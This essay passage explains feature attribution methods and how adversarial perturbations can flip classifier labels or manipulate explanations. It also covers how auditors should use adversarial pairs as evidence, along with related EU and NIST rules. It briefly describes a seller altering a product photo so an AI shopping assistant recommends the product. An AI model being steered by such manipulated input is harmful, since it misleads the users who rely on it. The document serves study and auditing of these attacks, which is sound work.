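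Slopes can miss what produced a score. Suppose that a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit for a score that depends on nothing else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to argue for integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline picture u, often plain black, to the picture x:

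share of value i = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(u + α(x − u))/∂xᵢ dα.

These shares always add up to F(x) − F(u), the difference between the two outputs.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no slopes, so it works on any classifier that people can run. The procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) is:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
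2. Grey out random selections of patches and record the classifier's output f(z) for each resulting picture z.
3. Give each z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer z is to the original.
4. Find the linear formula g, using at most K patches, that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Because the selections are random, two runs can produce different explanations for the same picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty, among others.

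SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when feature i joins:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all groups S that exclude i.

M is the number of features, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that only these shares have all three of the following properties: they add up to the output, a missing feature has a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, so programs have to approximate the formula when the input is an image.

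Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even in a simple example. Suppose a baker has enough eggs for one cake and enough flour for three, and so bakes one cake. With an empty kitchen as the baseline, integrated gradients give the eggs all the credit because the eggs limit the number of cakes. Shapley values give eggs and flour half each because neither makes a cake without the other. Under both methods, the credit adds up to one cake. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the mathematical version of this example, acknowledge that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

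### Attributing the shift in the linear pair

The linear panda classifier is the best case for attribution because its attributions can be computed exactly. The perturbation that changed the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" lowered the score by 1.18, and an attribution has to divide that change among 150,528 inputs.

For a linear classifier with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to

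φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

If we subtract the original picture's share from the altered picture's share, the average cancels and leaves the weight times the change. Every weight is 0.001 in size and every value moved by 2/255, so each pixel value receives

−0.001 × 2/255 ≈ −0.0000078.

The 150,528 shares add up to the full −1.18. Integrated gradients give the same shares, whatever baseline we use for the two pictures. The methods that disagreed about the cake agree completely here.

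A gradient map does much worse. Every slope is 0.001 in size in both pictures, so the two maps are the same uniform grey, and comparing them would not show that the label had changed.

LIME's explanation depends on how the picture is divided into patches. With 50 equal patches, and the same shade of grey replacing hidden patches in both pictures, each patch's contribution falls by about 0.024. An explanation limited to ten patches, as in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, leaves out about four-fifths of the shift. They acknowledge a related limit, that the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia is everywhere in the picture. An adversarial perturbation is also spread across the whole picture.

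### Correct but not intelligible

Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input and to be understandable to a person. They say people can't reasonably be expected to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. The linear pair has 150,528 equal contributions. An attribution that lists them is correct, and together with the weights it is enough to predict what the classifier will do with any nearby picture. The proof that no visible reason fits both pictures doesn't cover this attribution, whose terms include the pixel values. But nobody could understand it or use it as a reason for calling a panda a gibbon.

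Adding up the shares by region makes them easier to read. If one of the panda's ears covers a fiftieth of the picture, it accounts for 0.024 of the shift, as does a patch of background of the same size. These totals are correct, but they don't show what changed about the ear. It looks the same as before, and a different perturbation of it with the same budget might not have changed the score. The totals are easier to read because they leave out the fine pattern that changed the label.

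Attributions are much more useful when a few meaningful features matter most. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of new messages correctly, but LIME showed that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can see without any mathematics that these words have nothing to do with either topic, a flaw that the accuracy figure would not have revealed.

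The inputs also have to represent something. *Watching the Wrong Thing*, a forum post about two detectors of synthetic speech, points out that some components of one detector correspond to frequency bands, while the matching components of the other are abstract. It therefore makes sense to ask which frequencies carry the evidence in the first detector's components, but not in the second's.

### Same label, different explanation

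Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a different kind of pair, in which the pictures look alike and get the same label but different explanations. A wrong attribution map can do harm even if the label is right. In one of their examples, a doctor uses the map of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested explanations for 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet labelled correctly. The explanations came from gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contribution scores backwards through the network. The study perturbed the photographs and counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. Random noise of 8/255 reduced the overlap to below 30% on average for all three methods. Perturbations designed to change the explanation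 reduced it much further, although integrated gradients held up better than the other two. In one case, the explanation for a correctly labelled truck moved to a cloud above it.

The 30% overlap is less alarming than it sounds, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by only about 2%, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The calculated perturbations are more worrying because they visibly moved the bright areas. Ghorbani and colleagues call the perturbed pictures "perceptively indistinguishable", but Redgrave and Czajka's participants caught most of the pictures altered with that budget.

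Explanations that point to training examples were also unstable. For 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, the researchers listed the five training pictures that most influenced each prediction. After a calculated perturbation of the same size, only two of the five remained on average. For one sunflower, the most influential pictures changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased.

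Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a slight change to an image could also produce an explanation chosen in advance. They drew two ImageNet photographs at random and tried to alter one so that its explanation matched the other's, for example giving a dog the explanation of a cat. They did this 100 times for each of six methods, including gradient maps and integrated gradients. The new explanations closely resembled the targets, no label changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Results were comparable for three other network designs. The evidence that the changes are hardly visible is weaker, because it comes from similarity measures and the researchers' own inspection.

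### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues trace this instability to the shape of the network's output surface. All the pictures that get the same score for "dog" form a surface in the space of pictures, much as all the points at the same height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient and the explanation barely change along it. But if it bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient, and so changes the explanation, while the score stays the same.

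A circle shows how large the effect can be. Walking half a metre around a circle with a radius of 100 metres turns the perpendicular by about 0.3 degrees. On a circle with a radius of one metre, the same walk turns it by 29 degrees. The general result for two pictures p and q on the surface is

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and d is the distance along the surface. On a folded surface, d can be much longer than the straight line between the pictures, so two pictures may be almost identical and still have very different explanations. The inequality only limits how much an explanation can change, and the theorem covers gradient maps in networks without sharp corners. The experiments are what extend the finding to the other methods.

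Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar view by approximating how fast the slopes change. They conclude that the instability is in the network and that both maps are correct, because a gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact picture and changes only when that sensitivity does. They also point out that a linear model's map never changes. The linear panda pair therefore shows the opposite of their truck example, since its label changes while its gradient map stays exactly the same.

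An attribution map can mislead even when it correctly shows what the model is sensitive to. A doctor who looks at an area highlighted on a scan wants to know what about the tissue led to the label, and a sensitivity that disappears after an imperceptible change to the scan is poor evidence of that.

### The same problem in sound

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, found unstable explanations in programs that detect computer-generated songs. They altered 100 recordings and used two methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, to explain the classifications of three detectors. Their perturbation, designed to be quiet enough for the music to mask, changed the explanations but not the classifications. The altered recordings scored between 4.15 and 4.89 out of 5 on one computed measure of sound quality, compared with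 about 3.8 for a standard attack designed without regard to human hearing.

No listeners took part, so "inaudible" is a prediction here. The main results are ranks, which don't show how far the explanations moved. The three detectors had average ranks of 3.0, 4.2 and 7.8, where 1 is the easiest to change and 9 the hardest. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that detectors with self-attention are easier to steer than convolutional ones, but the most fragile and the most resistant detectors in their ranking both use self-attention. A more convincing pattern is that dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than classical and acoustic recordings with frequent silences. Busy sound hides a perturbation, just as a detailed texture like grass hides grain in a photograph.

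Instability can help detect attacks. *SARA* (2026) studied audio models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a voice is real, and looked for signs of an attack in that text alone. When the reasoning about rhythm and intonation went from coherent to incoherent, the probability that someone had perturbed the recording rose by 6.07%. This increase is too small to rely on by itself, but it might be worth combining with other signs.

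### Who chooses the method

Feature attributions can disagree even when no one has tampered with the input. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same prediction about one person. The model, a set of decision trees, used 12 facts about the person to predict income. The methods were two versions of SHAP, LIME, and DiCE, which derives its attributions from counterfactual explanations. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first fact in the list, while DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth.

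The methods measure different things, which may make the comparison seem unfair, but Bordt and colleagues say this difference is their point. Each method rests on reasonable choices, and no fact about the model determines which one gives the real reason. This is manageable for engineers debugging their own model, who can try all four and follow up on anything odd. But when an explanation is used to defend a decision, such as a bank's refusal, whoever provides it can shape it by choosing the method.

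A heat map centred on the nodule in the patient's altered chest scan would prove little, because another well-regarded attribution method might have highlighted a rib.

SHAP could also explain the same prediction quite differently depending on which of two models had made it, even though the models, which Bordt and colleagues trained on diabetes data, agreed on 94% of their predictions. The researchers then trained a breast cancer classifier to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only the explanations might not have noticed that one classifier had learned nothing about cancer.

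Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and others that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that every method depends on assumptions its users must choose.

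### Readable gradients

An ordinary network's gradient map looks like scattered dots, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people can see. When an attacker makes large changes to fool these networks, the altered pictures also tend to show recognisable features of the wrong class. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), readable gradients seem to be a property of robust models, however developers make them robust.

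Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a reason. They measure how well a picture x matches its gradient map z by the alignment

|x·z| / ‖z‖.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this is also the distance from x to the decision boundary. If a two-pixel picture is (3, 4) and the weights are also (3, 4), the map is a copy of the picture and the boundary is 5 away. If the weights are instead (4, −2.5), the map looks nothing like the picture and the boundary is only 0.42 away. In this simple case, a robust classifier must have a map that resembles the picture.

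Deep networks follow the rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 with different degrees of robustness, and typical alignment on ImageNet rose with typical distance to the boundary. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off. They warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing. A map could look very like a panda without showing which parts of the panda determined the label.

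Readable gradients don't guarantee robustness either, so a classifier with an attractive heat map can still be easy to fool. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with even small perturbations produces such gradients. The resulting models are about as accurate as ordinary ones but not very robust.

### Smoother explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed a way to make explanations steadier. The sharp corners of ReLU functions make a network's output surface bend abruptly. Their method leaves the network alone when it labels a picture, but calculates the explanation on a copy in which a rounded function replaces each ReLU:

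softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)).

A smaller β gives a rounder corner and proportionally lowers the limit on how far a gradient map can change. A value of about 1 largely restored the original explanations of manipulated pictures for all six methods. Smoothed explanations were also substantially harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, did about equally well but typically needs 10 to 50 times as much computation.

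The drawback is that the smoothed explanation describes the copy rather than the original network. If Ghorbani and colleagues are right that an unstable map accurately reflects an unstable network, smoothing hides some of that instability. This may suit a doctor who wants to know roughly where the network found its evidence. It is much less suitable for someone investigating an adversarial pair, who wants to find the sensitivities that smoothing removes.

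### Checking one method against another

A recipient can ask for several explanations and check whether they agree. If they disagree, the answer depends on the method. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some methods share assumptions. Sarpong and Commey list methods with different names that calculate the same quantity, or nearly the same one. These methods will agree whether or not their assumptions suit the problem. On the linear pair, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions, but neither provides a usable reason.

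Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. If a bank had to complete one, it could still choose its assumptions but would have to disclose them, so an applicant's expert could repeat the calculation and try alternatives.

Checking explanations against a known answer is better still. This is possible with detectors of manipulated faces, because the makers of the test videos know which parts of the face they changed. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) modified LIME, SHAP and two similar methods to use adversarially generated samples, and the modified versions mostly marked the manipulated regions more accurately. The same test wouldn't help with the linear panda pair, because the perturbation changed every pixel value by the same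 amount, so there is no region to find.

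## What an adversarial pair proves in an audit

An adversarial pair is attractive evidence for an auditor because it is easy to check. The auditor might argue that the classifier is defective because it gave different labels to two pictures that people can't tell apart.

This argument proves too much. It would count against every useful classifier, including a perfect one.

### From panda to gibbon in 255 steps

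An auditor can fade an ordinary 8-bit photograph of a panda into one of a gibbon, of the same size, in 255 equal steps, rounding every pixel value to the nearest whole level. A value that is 40 in the panda photograph and 200 in the gibbon photograph is 103 after a hundred steps. Since no value can differ between the photographs by more than 255 levels, no value changes by more than one level per step.

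A perfect classifier labels the first picture "panda" and the last "gibbon", so its label must change between two neighbouring pictures somewhere in the series. Adding a label such as "neither" for the middle pictures only creates a second change. Neighbouring pictures differ by at most 1/255 in each pixel value, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed almost all alterations of that size.

If even a one-level change might be visible, the steps between two differently labelled pictures can be made smaller by changing only one colour value by one level each time. For a GoogLeNet-sized picture, this takes at most 150,528 × 255 = 38,384,640 steps. Somewhere along the way, two neighbouring pictures still get different labels, although they differ by one level in one value.

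Such a pair is also easy to find with any classifier that gives the two photographs different labels. The auditor queries the classifier on both ends of the 255-step fade and then on the picture in the middle, keeps a half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Eight halvings are enough, so the search takes ten queries.

### The sorites problem

The auditor's argument assumes that two pictures that look the same should get the same label. If we apply that premise to each of the 255 steps in the fade from the panda photograph to the gibbon photograph, the gibbon photograph should get the label "panda". Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites. In a similar example, one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so apparently no amount of sand is a heap.

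The premise causes trouble because a chain of indistinguishable steps can add up to a noticeable difference. Someone might not feel the difference between 100 and 101 grams, or between 101 and 102, but easily feel the difference between 100 and 150. In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), the philosopher Michael Dummett concluded that the rules for words such as "red" are incoherent, because they require the same verdict for any two things that look the same, and no consistent set of verdicts along such a chain can do that.

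Delia Graff Fara disagreed in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001). She argued that if one thing looks the same as a second, and the second looks the same as a third, then the first looks the same as the third, and that experience gives no good reason to think otherwise. If so, some neighbours in the fade must look different, even if nobody notices. This wouldn't help the auditor, whose evidence is that people do no better than chance at telling two images apart in some test. People can do no better than chance on every pair of neighbours and still easily tell the two ends apart.

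Philosophers also disagree about what a perfect classifier would do with the middle of the fade. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On that view, one picture in the fade is the last one of a panda, and a perfect classifier would change its label right after it. Others think that being a picture of a panda is a matter of degree, which a gradually changing score represents better than a label. But a classifier that has to label every picture must change its label between two pictures that look alike.

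### Where the boundary should not be

A label change is evidence of a defect only if it happens between pictures that people confidently label the same way. Suppose a group of people label a series of pictures in which a panda gradually fades into a gibbon. At the start they all say "panda". In the middle, where the pictures look like double exposures, they disagree or give up, and at the end they all say "gibbon". A good classifier may change its label anywhere in the disputed stretch. But if it changes its label between the third and fourth pictures, where everyone still confidently says "panda", it has made a mistake.

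The auditor therefore needs a different argument:

1. People confidently and unanimously label both pictures "panda".
2. The correct label is the one that people would give.
3. The classifier gives the two pictures different labels.
4. So the classifier is wrong about at least one easy picture.

This argument can't count against a perfect classifier, because such a classifier agrees with people wherever people agree with one another. Freiesleben lists flipping a label and misclassifying an input among the concepts that researchers often confuse, and an auditor has to prove misclassification. Most published adversarial pairs meet this standard easily. The original panda picture, for example, is an ordinary photograph that nobody would hesitate to label.

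Even if 20 out of 20 people say "panda", up to 14% of the wider population might disagree (with 95% confidence). If 100 out of 100 say it, the limit falls to 3%. Participants should also be able to answer "cannot tell", and those who label the altered picture shouldn't have seen the original, because it would give the answer away.

A classifier can get an easy picture wrong in an ordinary test, but its developer may blame bad light or an odd pose. An adversarial pair rules out that explanation because the classifier correctly labels the other picture, which has the same light and pose.

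Whether one adversarial pair shows that a product is defective depends on what its maker promised. A single pair refutes a claim about all pictures, such as "no change of 1/255 will alter a correct label". It hardly affects the claim that a classifier is 95% accurate, which can be true even if every picture the classifier labels correctly has an adversarial example nearby.

### Similar treatment for similar people

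The premise that failed along the fade resembles a principle of justice, that like cases deserve like treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave this principle a precise form. They assume a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the purpose of a decision, such as lending. Their classifier M gives each person a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and must satisfy

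D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. This is called a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is half the sum of the differences between the two people's probabilities, so that D runs from 0 for identical chances to 1 for completely different outcomes. In words, two people's chances may differ only as much as the people do.

A hard label, which puts all the probability on one outcome, can't meet this condition at a boundary. D between a picture labelled "panda" and one labelled "gibbon" is 1. If d between neighbours in the fade is 1/255, the condition allows a D of at most 1/255. Hard labels can therefore meet the condition only if every picture in the fade has the same label.

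Graded outcomes solve the problem. Let picture number k in the fade get the label "panda" with probability 1 − k/255 and "gibbon" otherwise. For two neighbours, D is then

½ × (1/255 + 1/255) = 1/255,

which is exactly what the condition allows. The two ends still get completely different outcomes.

Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter version of D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities for the same outcome. If two people are 0.01 apart and one has a 50% chance of an outcome, the other has at most about a 50.5% chance. Even the graded fade fails under this version, because at its ends a probability falls from 1/255 to zero. To meet the stricter condition, a classifier must never give an outcome zero probability for one picture if it gives that outcome a positive probability for a neighbour.

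The published panda pair breaks the milder version of the condition. The network's confidence in "panda" fell from 57.7% to at most 0.7%, so D was at least 0.57. If we take 1/255 as the distance between the two pictures, that is about 145 times the limit. In a classifier that met the condition, the scores would change gradually near the decision boundary, and the two leading labels would be almost equally likely on both sides. A large jump in the scores is therefore a warning sign even before anyone asks people to label the pictures.

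Random outcomes may not satisfy the people concerned. Two loan applicants with a 50% and a 51% chance of approval have had similar treatment, but one may still get the loan while the other doesn't, and losing a random draw is a poor reason for a refusal. For a chest scan, it makes more sense to show the doctor the probability than to draw a label at random. But the doctor still has to decide whether to do a biopsy, and any fixed threshold brings the hard boundary back. Dwork and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds after any further processing of the drawn outcome, but that doesn't cover applying a threshold to the probabilities.

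Treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make a classifier good, either. A classifier that gives everyone the same probability of each outcome always meets this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

Much depends on who chooses d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) objects that the definition doesn't settle what "similar" means, and mentions Ilvento's proposal to ask a human arbiter. For pictures, tests of what people can see and how they label things can help decide which ones are similar. *Fairness Through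 Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, but its guarantee covers similar groups rather than similar individuals, so a classifier with a single adversarial pair could easily meet it.

Dwork and colleagues apply their condition to real individuals, not to every encoding of an individual. The two chest scans show the same patient, so strictly speaking the condition doesn't cover them. Extending it to them seems reasonable, since a patient is at least as similar to herself as to anyone else, but an auditor who relies on this extension should say so.

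### What a pair leaves open

An adversarial pair doesn't show how often the classifier makes mistakes in use. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of zero, but that figure comes from deliberately searching for the worst picture near each original, and the photos a classifier normally receives aren't selected that way.

If the auditor made the second picture, the pair shows that somebody could have fooled the classifier, not that anybody did so in the disputed case. Proving that somebody did usually requires an earlier copy of the file, and the person who altered the file may be the one who has it. Zhang and colleagues describe a seller who alters a product photograph so that an AI shopping assistant recommends the product. The altered photograph looks like a routine submission, which makes the manipulation hard to attribute.

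An adversarial pair also doesn't show who is at fault. The same pair could exist for a network whose maker never ran a standard attack and for one whose maker ran several, published the results and warned hospitals not to rely on the network alone. Deciding which maker was careless requires evidence about what each of them knew and did.

Finally, an adversarial pair is little evidence for or against discrimination. Both pictures show the same person with the same apparent sex and skin colour, so those traits can't account for the difference between the labels. The classifier might still treat men and women differently in general. To test for that, an auditor has to change the trait and keep the rest the same, as with the resubmitted loan application. Adversarial searches could help by showing whether pictures of one group tend to lie closer to the boundary than pictures of another. If so,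 the group closer to the boundary would be more exposed to attacks and accidents.

### Do worst cases matter?

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that small perturbations have much to do with real security. They grouped attackers by what each is free to submit. Some can only make invisible changes to a given picture, some can make any change that keeps its content, and some can submit anything. They found realistic examples of the less restricted attackers, but no compelling case in which the changed picture had to be indistinguishable from the original.

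An attacker may have an easier option than an adversarial example, and fooling the classifier may not be enough. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can spray the number plate to spoil the photograph, whereas making the software misread the plate may just lead a person to review it. A forged cheque has to get past the bank teller as well as the machine.

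An attacker can submit an unaltered picture and hope that the classifier misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that many defences make this attack easier by raising the ordinary error rate. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs fooled it with objects such as a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

Nobody had broken a well-known robust network for MNIST digits with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. In one test, drawing a line at a random angle across a digit fooled it after a median of six attempts, though people can still read a digit with a line through it. An audit that tried only small perturbations would have rated this network as highly robust.

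Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument in a separate passage. He argued that, for security, the share of possible inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method picks a single point near each picture, a tiny part of the input space, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify that point. Goodfellow recommends weighing accuracy with and without an attacker according to the conditions in which people will use the model.

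This can be a simple calculation. Suppose a robust network is 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered pictures, but keeps 60% accuracy under attacks that reduce the ordinary one to zero. If a share p of the pictures comes from attackers and all errors cost the same, the robust network makes fewer mistakes when

60p > 8.5(1 − p),

which means when attackers supply more than about one picture in eight. Few hospitals face anything like that. For one robust model that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the break-even share was 7.1%. The threshold would be much lower if errors caused by attackers did more damage than ordinary ones, as they well might if the attacker chose the victim.

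Zhang and colleagues have since found the kind of case that was missing in 2018, in which an attack works best if the change is imperceptible. People who ask an AI assistant about a photograph assume that it sees what they see, and a visible alteration would make them suspicious. The altered chest scan is similar, because a radiologist may look at it.

The objection applies only to claims about security, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge other reasons to study small perturbations. If a hospital says its network labels a scan "clear" because the nodule is small, an adversarial pair can refute that explanation even if no attacker would produce it. But an auditor who wants to know how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis next year would learn much more from a large random sample of ordinary scans.

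### What an audit report should contain

An auditor who presents one striking pair may have tried one picture or ten thousand. To let readers judge the result, a report should state:

- How the auditor chose the pictures. They should be a random sample of what the system handles in practice, fixed before the first search, so that nobody can quietly drop the pictures on which the search failed or succeeded.
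- The budget and the human test that justifies it. The test should use the same attack and the same kind of picture as the audit, since both affect what people notice.
- The search method, including the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and any changes made to deal with a particular defence.
- The access that the maker gave the auditor.
- The success rate, as a share of the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with.
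- The spread of the distances. Two classifiers may both fail on every picture at 8/255, although one typically needs a change of 7/255 and the other only 1/255.

The auditor should also save every altered picture in the format the system normally receives and check its label again. The printed panda pair might not have passed this check.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for describing an attacker's access to a system. The report, also known as NIST AI 100-2, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box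 knowledge, but researchers assume it to test the worst case.

A successful search is equally convincing whatever access the auditor had, but a failed one means much less if the maker refused to hand over the weights. An auditor who has the weights can also check a white-box search by comparing it with a black-box one. The auditor can always ignore the weights and copy the black-box attack, so a white-box search that finds fewer adversarial examples isn't working properly. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and found worrying examples of it in published papers.

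Suppose an auditor draws 300 pictures at random and the search finds no adversarial example for any of them. If the search would succeed on a share p of all such pictures, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the search would succeed on less than about 1% of such pictures. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of pictures tested, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pictures.

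This limit applies only to that search. If the auditor had searched with random patterns, 300 pictures like the one in the linear panda example would have given the same 1% limit, even though every one of them had an adversarial example within the budget. Testing more pictures this way wouldn't reveal the problem.

If the search succeeds on 12 of the 300 pictures, the estimated success rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%. The share of pictures that have an adversarial example could be far higher than 7%, because the interval accounts for chance in which pictures were sampled but not for adversarial examples the search missed. A better search may overturn the result, so a report should give its date and the exact version of the model. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed to be weaker than reported.

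### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. High-risk uses of image systems include remote biometric identification and safety components for robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. These requirements would not normally apply to a program that sorts animal photographs.

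Machine learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance both to attacks and to natural changes in the inputs, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025). Article 15 of the Act treats the two separately. Its paragraph on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial examples come under its paragraph on cybersecurity, which deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities and requires makers to take measures against such examples "where appropriate".

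If a scan's label changed because somebody saved the scan in another format, that would be a question of robustness, whereas a scan altered by an intruder would be a question of cybersecurity. But a clinic that altered scans on a system it was entitled to use might not count as an unauthorised third party.

Article 15 doesn't set a budget, a test or a pass mark. Makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require them to declare its robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the provisions and hope to inform that work. An auditor who found one adversarial pair would still have to argue that the maker's protection was inappropriate for the system's use. A high success rate with a well-known search would be much better evidence for that argument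 than a single pair.

Official technical standards should eventually make this easier, because the law presumes that systems following them comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 15, among other duties, to December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 15 will apply from 2 August 2028. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers later units of the same unchanged model if the maker sold at least one unit before the relevant date.

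The same regulation adds two other ways to satisfy or narrow Article 15. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can also limit the duties for some AI products where existing product law protects people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Either route could mean that an adversarial pair is judged mainly under another law.

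Under the regulation, a company that turns another maker's system into a high-risk one will be able to ask the original maker for the system's known failure modes and for technical access to test it, unless that maker clearly ruled out such a use. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Neither provision entitles the patient's lawyer to a copy of the network.

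In the United States, NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence, and they do not recommend how much risk to accept. They warn that most defences against adversarial attacks are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and may fail against new attacks.

The European and American texts also define adversarial examples differently. Article 15 defines them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would include a picture made from scratch, with no original. One passage in NIST AI 100-2 describes them as inputs that are similar to an original but change the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Read literally, that would include two neighbouring pictures from the disputed middle of the fade, although another passage says that the model misclassifies adversarial examples. An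 auditor who cites the European definition should add that the two pictures are close, and one who cites the American passage should add that people agree on the correct label.
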